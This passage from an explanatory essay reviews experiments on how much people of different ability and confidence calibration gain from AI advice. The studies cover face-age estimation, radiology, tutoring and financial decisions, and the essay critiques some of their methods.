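| Answers switched | 22 | 17.5 |
| Mistakes corrected | 16 | 10 |
| Right answers given up | 6 | 7.5 |
| Net gain | 10 | 2.5 |

Both people are equally willing to switch, but the weaker one gains four times as much because they have more mistakes to correct. If the AI were less accurate than the weaker person, switching more often would lead that person to make more errors.

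The largest test of who gains from working with AI used a task like the one in the face experiment described earlier. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 participants in the United States to judge from photographs of faces how likely each of 160 people was to be over 21. A random two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate on half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone.

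Caplin and colleagues measured two traits on the 80 photographs that everyone judged without help. Ability was the share of correct answers. Confidence calibration was how close a person's average confidence came to that share, so someone who was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time was off by 15 points. The gains were measured on the other 80 photographs, so the same run of bad luck could not both lower a person's ability score and inflate their gain.

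The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average, from 65.5%. People whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less, and people whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. The regression implies the following gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

| | Poor calibration | Good calibration |
|---|---|---|
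| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Measurement error had made the effect of ability look smaller than it was, as it would in the grade experiment. Caplin and colleagues corrected for it by repeatedly splitting the 80 photographs that participants judged unaided into two halves. With the correction, the difference for ability grew from 2.2 points to 4.8, and the difference for calibration grew from 1.4 to 1.8.

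Participants saw the AI's estimate immediately, so nobody can calculate how much it changed each person's answer, but the results for photographs that the AI got right and wrong give a rough idea. On those it got right, people were correct 70% of the time without the AI and 13.6 points more often with it, so the AI eliminated about 45% of their mistakes. Had it eliminated the same share for everyone, people with one standard deviation more ability would have gained 1.9 points less, because they made fewer mistakes without the AI. They actually gained 2.6 points less, with a standard error of 0.8.

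On photographs that the AI got wrong, people with the AI lost 17.4 points. If weaker performers had been swayed more, they should have lost an unusually large share of their correct answers. If everyone had been swayed equally, stronger performers would have lost 1.1 points more, since they had more correct answers to lose. The estimate was 1.6 points more, with a standard error of 1.3. Both results fit the simple explanation that weak and strong performers were swayed about equally and the weak ones had more to gain.

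The same calculation applies to an experiment that compared participants by education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), access to an AI assistant raised the share who found the root cause of a problem from 49.5% to 84.1% among less educated participants and from 64.7% to 88.1% among more educated ones. The less educated group gained 11 percentage points more, but the assistant eliminated about two thirds of the failures in both groups.

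Weaker users don't always gain more. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports an experiment with 318 university students. Those with more prior knowledge or from higher-ranked universities tended to benefit more, and these students were more likely to question the assistant and take the initiative. The experiment measured how much students learned, and a student can adopt a correct answer without learning from it.

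### Two analyses of the same radiologists

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the face experiment, applied its approach to the data that Yu and colleagues had used. Martin included all 227 radiologists. For each patient, Martin measured a radiologist's ability and calibration on all the other patients that radiologist had assessed without AI. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the average of five experts' answers.

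The AI helped much less than it had with faces, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. The table shows how the gain changed, in percentage points, with each standard deviation of ability or calibration.

| Traits in the analysis | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.009 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

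The estimated effect of ability doubles when the analysis includes calibration, because the two traits are correlated (at about 0.7, judging from the figures) but have opposite effects on the gain. More accurate radiologists had fewer mistakes to correct, which lowered their gain, but they were usually also better judges of their own accuracy, which raised it. An analysis of ability alone combines these two effects, which partly cancel.

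Yu and colleagues concluded that weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more, but the estimated benefit in their study was also larger for weaker radiologists, though not significantly. They had fewer radiologists and did not adjust for calibration. They also measured skill by errors in probability, which depend on a radiologist's confidence as well as on whether the diagnosis is right. When Martin restricted the analysis to 140 radiologists, using a list supplied with the earlier study's code, neither ability (p = 0.20) nor calibration (p = 0.25) had a significant effect.

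The result for ability held up better than the result for calibration. The association with ability stayed negative in every check Martin ran, including one limited to the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. The result for calibration was not significant with a finer measure that compares stated probabilities with outcomes in ten bands (p = 0.24). Martin did not preregister the analysis, and stresses that it shows associations, not what would happen if a radiologist's skill or calibration changed.

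### What people believe about their own skill

People can adjust only to what they believe their ability is. Someone who has an RMSE of 5 but thinks it is 3, and is otherwise perfectly rational, will give the good AI a weight of 0.53 when they should give it 0.94. Weaker performers will therefore be swayed more only if they know they are weak.

In the face experiment, nearly 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The least able were also among the worst calibrated. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the AI reduced the gap in accuracy between the upper and lower quartiles from 5.8 points to 3.9, and that it would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The 2.3-point estimate assumes that better calibration would change how people use the AI, which the experiment did not test.

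The results were also consistent with overconfident people being swayed less. Participants who were one standard deviation more confident relative to their accuracy gained 2.5 points less from the AI on photographs it got right and lost 1.9 points less on photographs it got wrong, though the second difference was not significant.

It is less clear whether good calibration itself helps or only lower confidence. Of two overconfident people with equal ability, the better calibrated is the less confident. With an AI that beats 94% of people, almost anything that makes users doubt themselves will improve their results. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need many underconfident participants, and Caplin and colleagues had too few to test them separately. Using an AI that is worse than most of its users would also help separate them, because underconfident people should then do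 badly by following it too often.

Confidence in a particular answer is more directly linked to switching. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants, who had rated their confidence before seeing its answer. Participants switched 82% of the time at the lowest of five confidence levels and 36% at the highest. The relationship held after adjusting for whether the participant and the AI were right, so accuracy alone does not explain it.

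General self-confidence may matter less. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's overall confidence in themselves and in the AI was related to whether they asked for advice but not to how much they relied on it. Participants received advice on only two trials, so the experiment could easily have missed a relationship. But people may instead judge each answer individually and pay little attention to how good they are in general.

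He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested overestimation more directly. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw advice from an AI that was right four times out of six, and could then change their answers. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

| Participants' estimate of their own score | Switched when they disagreed with the AI | Correct-switch rate | Correct-keep rate |
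|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. That may be true, but their measure of overestimation depends on what people did with the advice. Two people might each get three questions right alone and expect to finish with four. If one accepts a useful correction, that person finishes with four and counts as accurate. If the other rejects it, that person finishes with three and counts as overestimating. Both had the same opinion of themselves, and only their use of the AI put them in different groups.

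The last column supports this suspicion. If overconfidence made people stick to their own answers, those who overestimated their scores should have been especially good at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. They were the worst at it, which makes sense if the group consists largely of people who scored low, for whatever reason.

The same problem affects the second half of the experiment, in which some participants worked through four questions with the correct answers explained. On a new set of questions, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, though the rise was not significant. The share of disagreements in which people switched hardly changed in either group. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But people who do better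 than they expected on six questions have often been lucky, and would probably have done worse on the next six without a tutorial. He and colleagues also had participants who received no tutorial, and comparing their change in accuracy with that of the tutorial participants would show how much of the drop was regression to the mean.

Experience in a field may make people more confident in their own judgement without making them better at the task. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the questions that the AI got right. When they saw the AI's answer without an explanation, the tutors still got 21% of these questions wrong, compared with 13% for the public. The difference was no longer significant when the AI's reasoning was explained in writing, perhaps because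 the tutors could then assess the reasoning as well as the answer.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that self-perceived experts in personal finance accepted less and less of an AI's advice over a series of decisions, although all of it was sound. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld advice on some decisions, but withholding advice tended to reduce acceptance among people who thought they knew little about finance. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so the self-perceived experts had no evidence that might have changed their opinion of their own expertise.

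Researchers can provide that evidence. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), they helped some participants calibrate their self-confidence. These participants more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and only their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%. Part of their advantage came from better first answers, since they were already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's predictions. The training phase of the grade experiment gave participants similar evidence, but nobody asked them afterwards how good they thought they were, so it isn't known whether the weakest predictors had noticed how weak they were.
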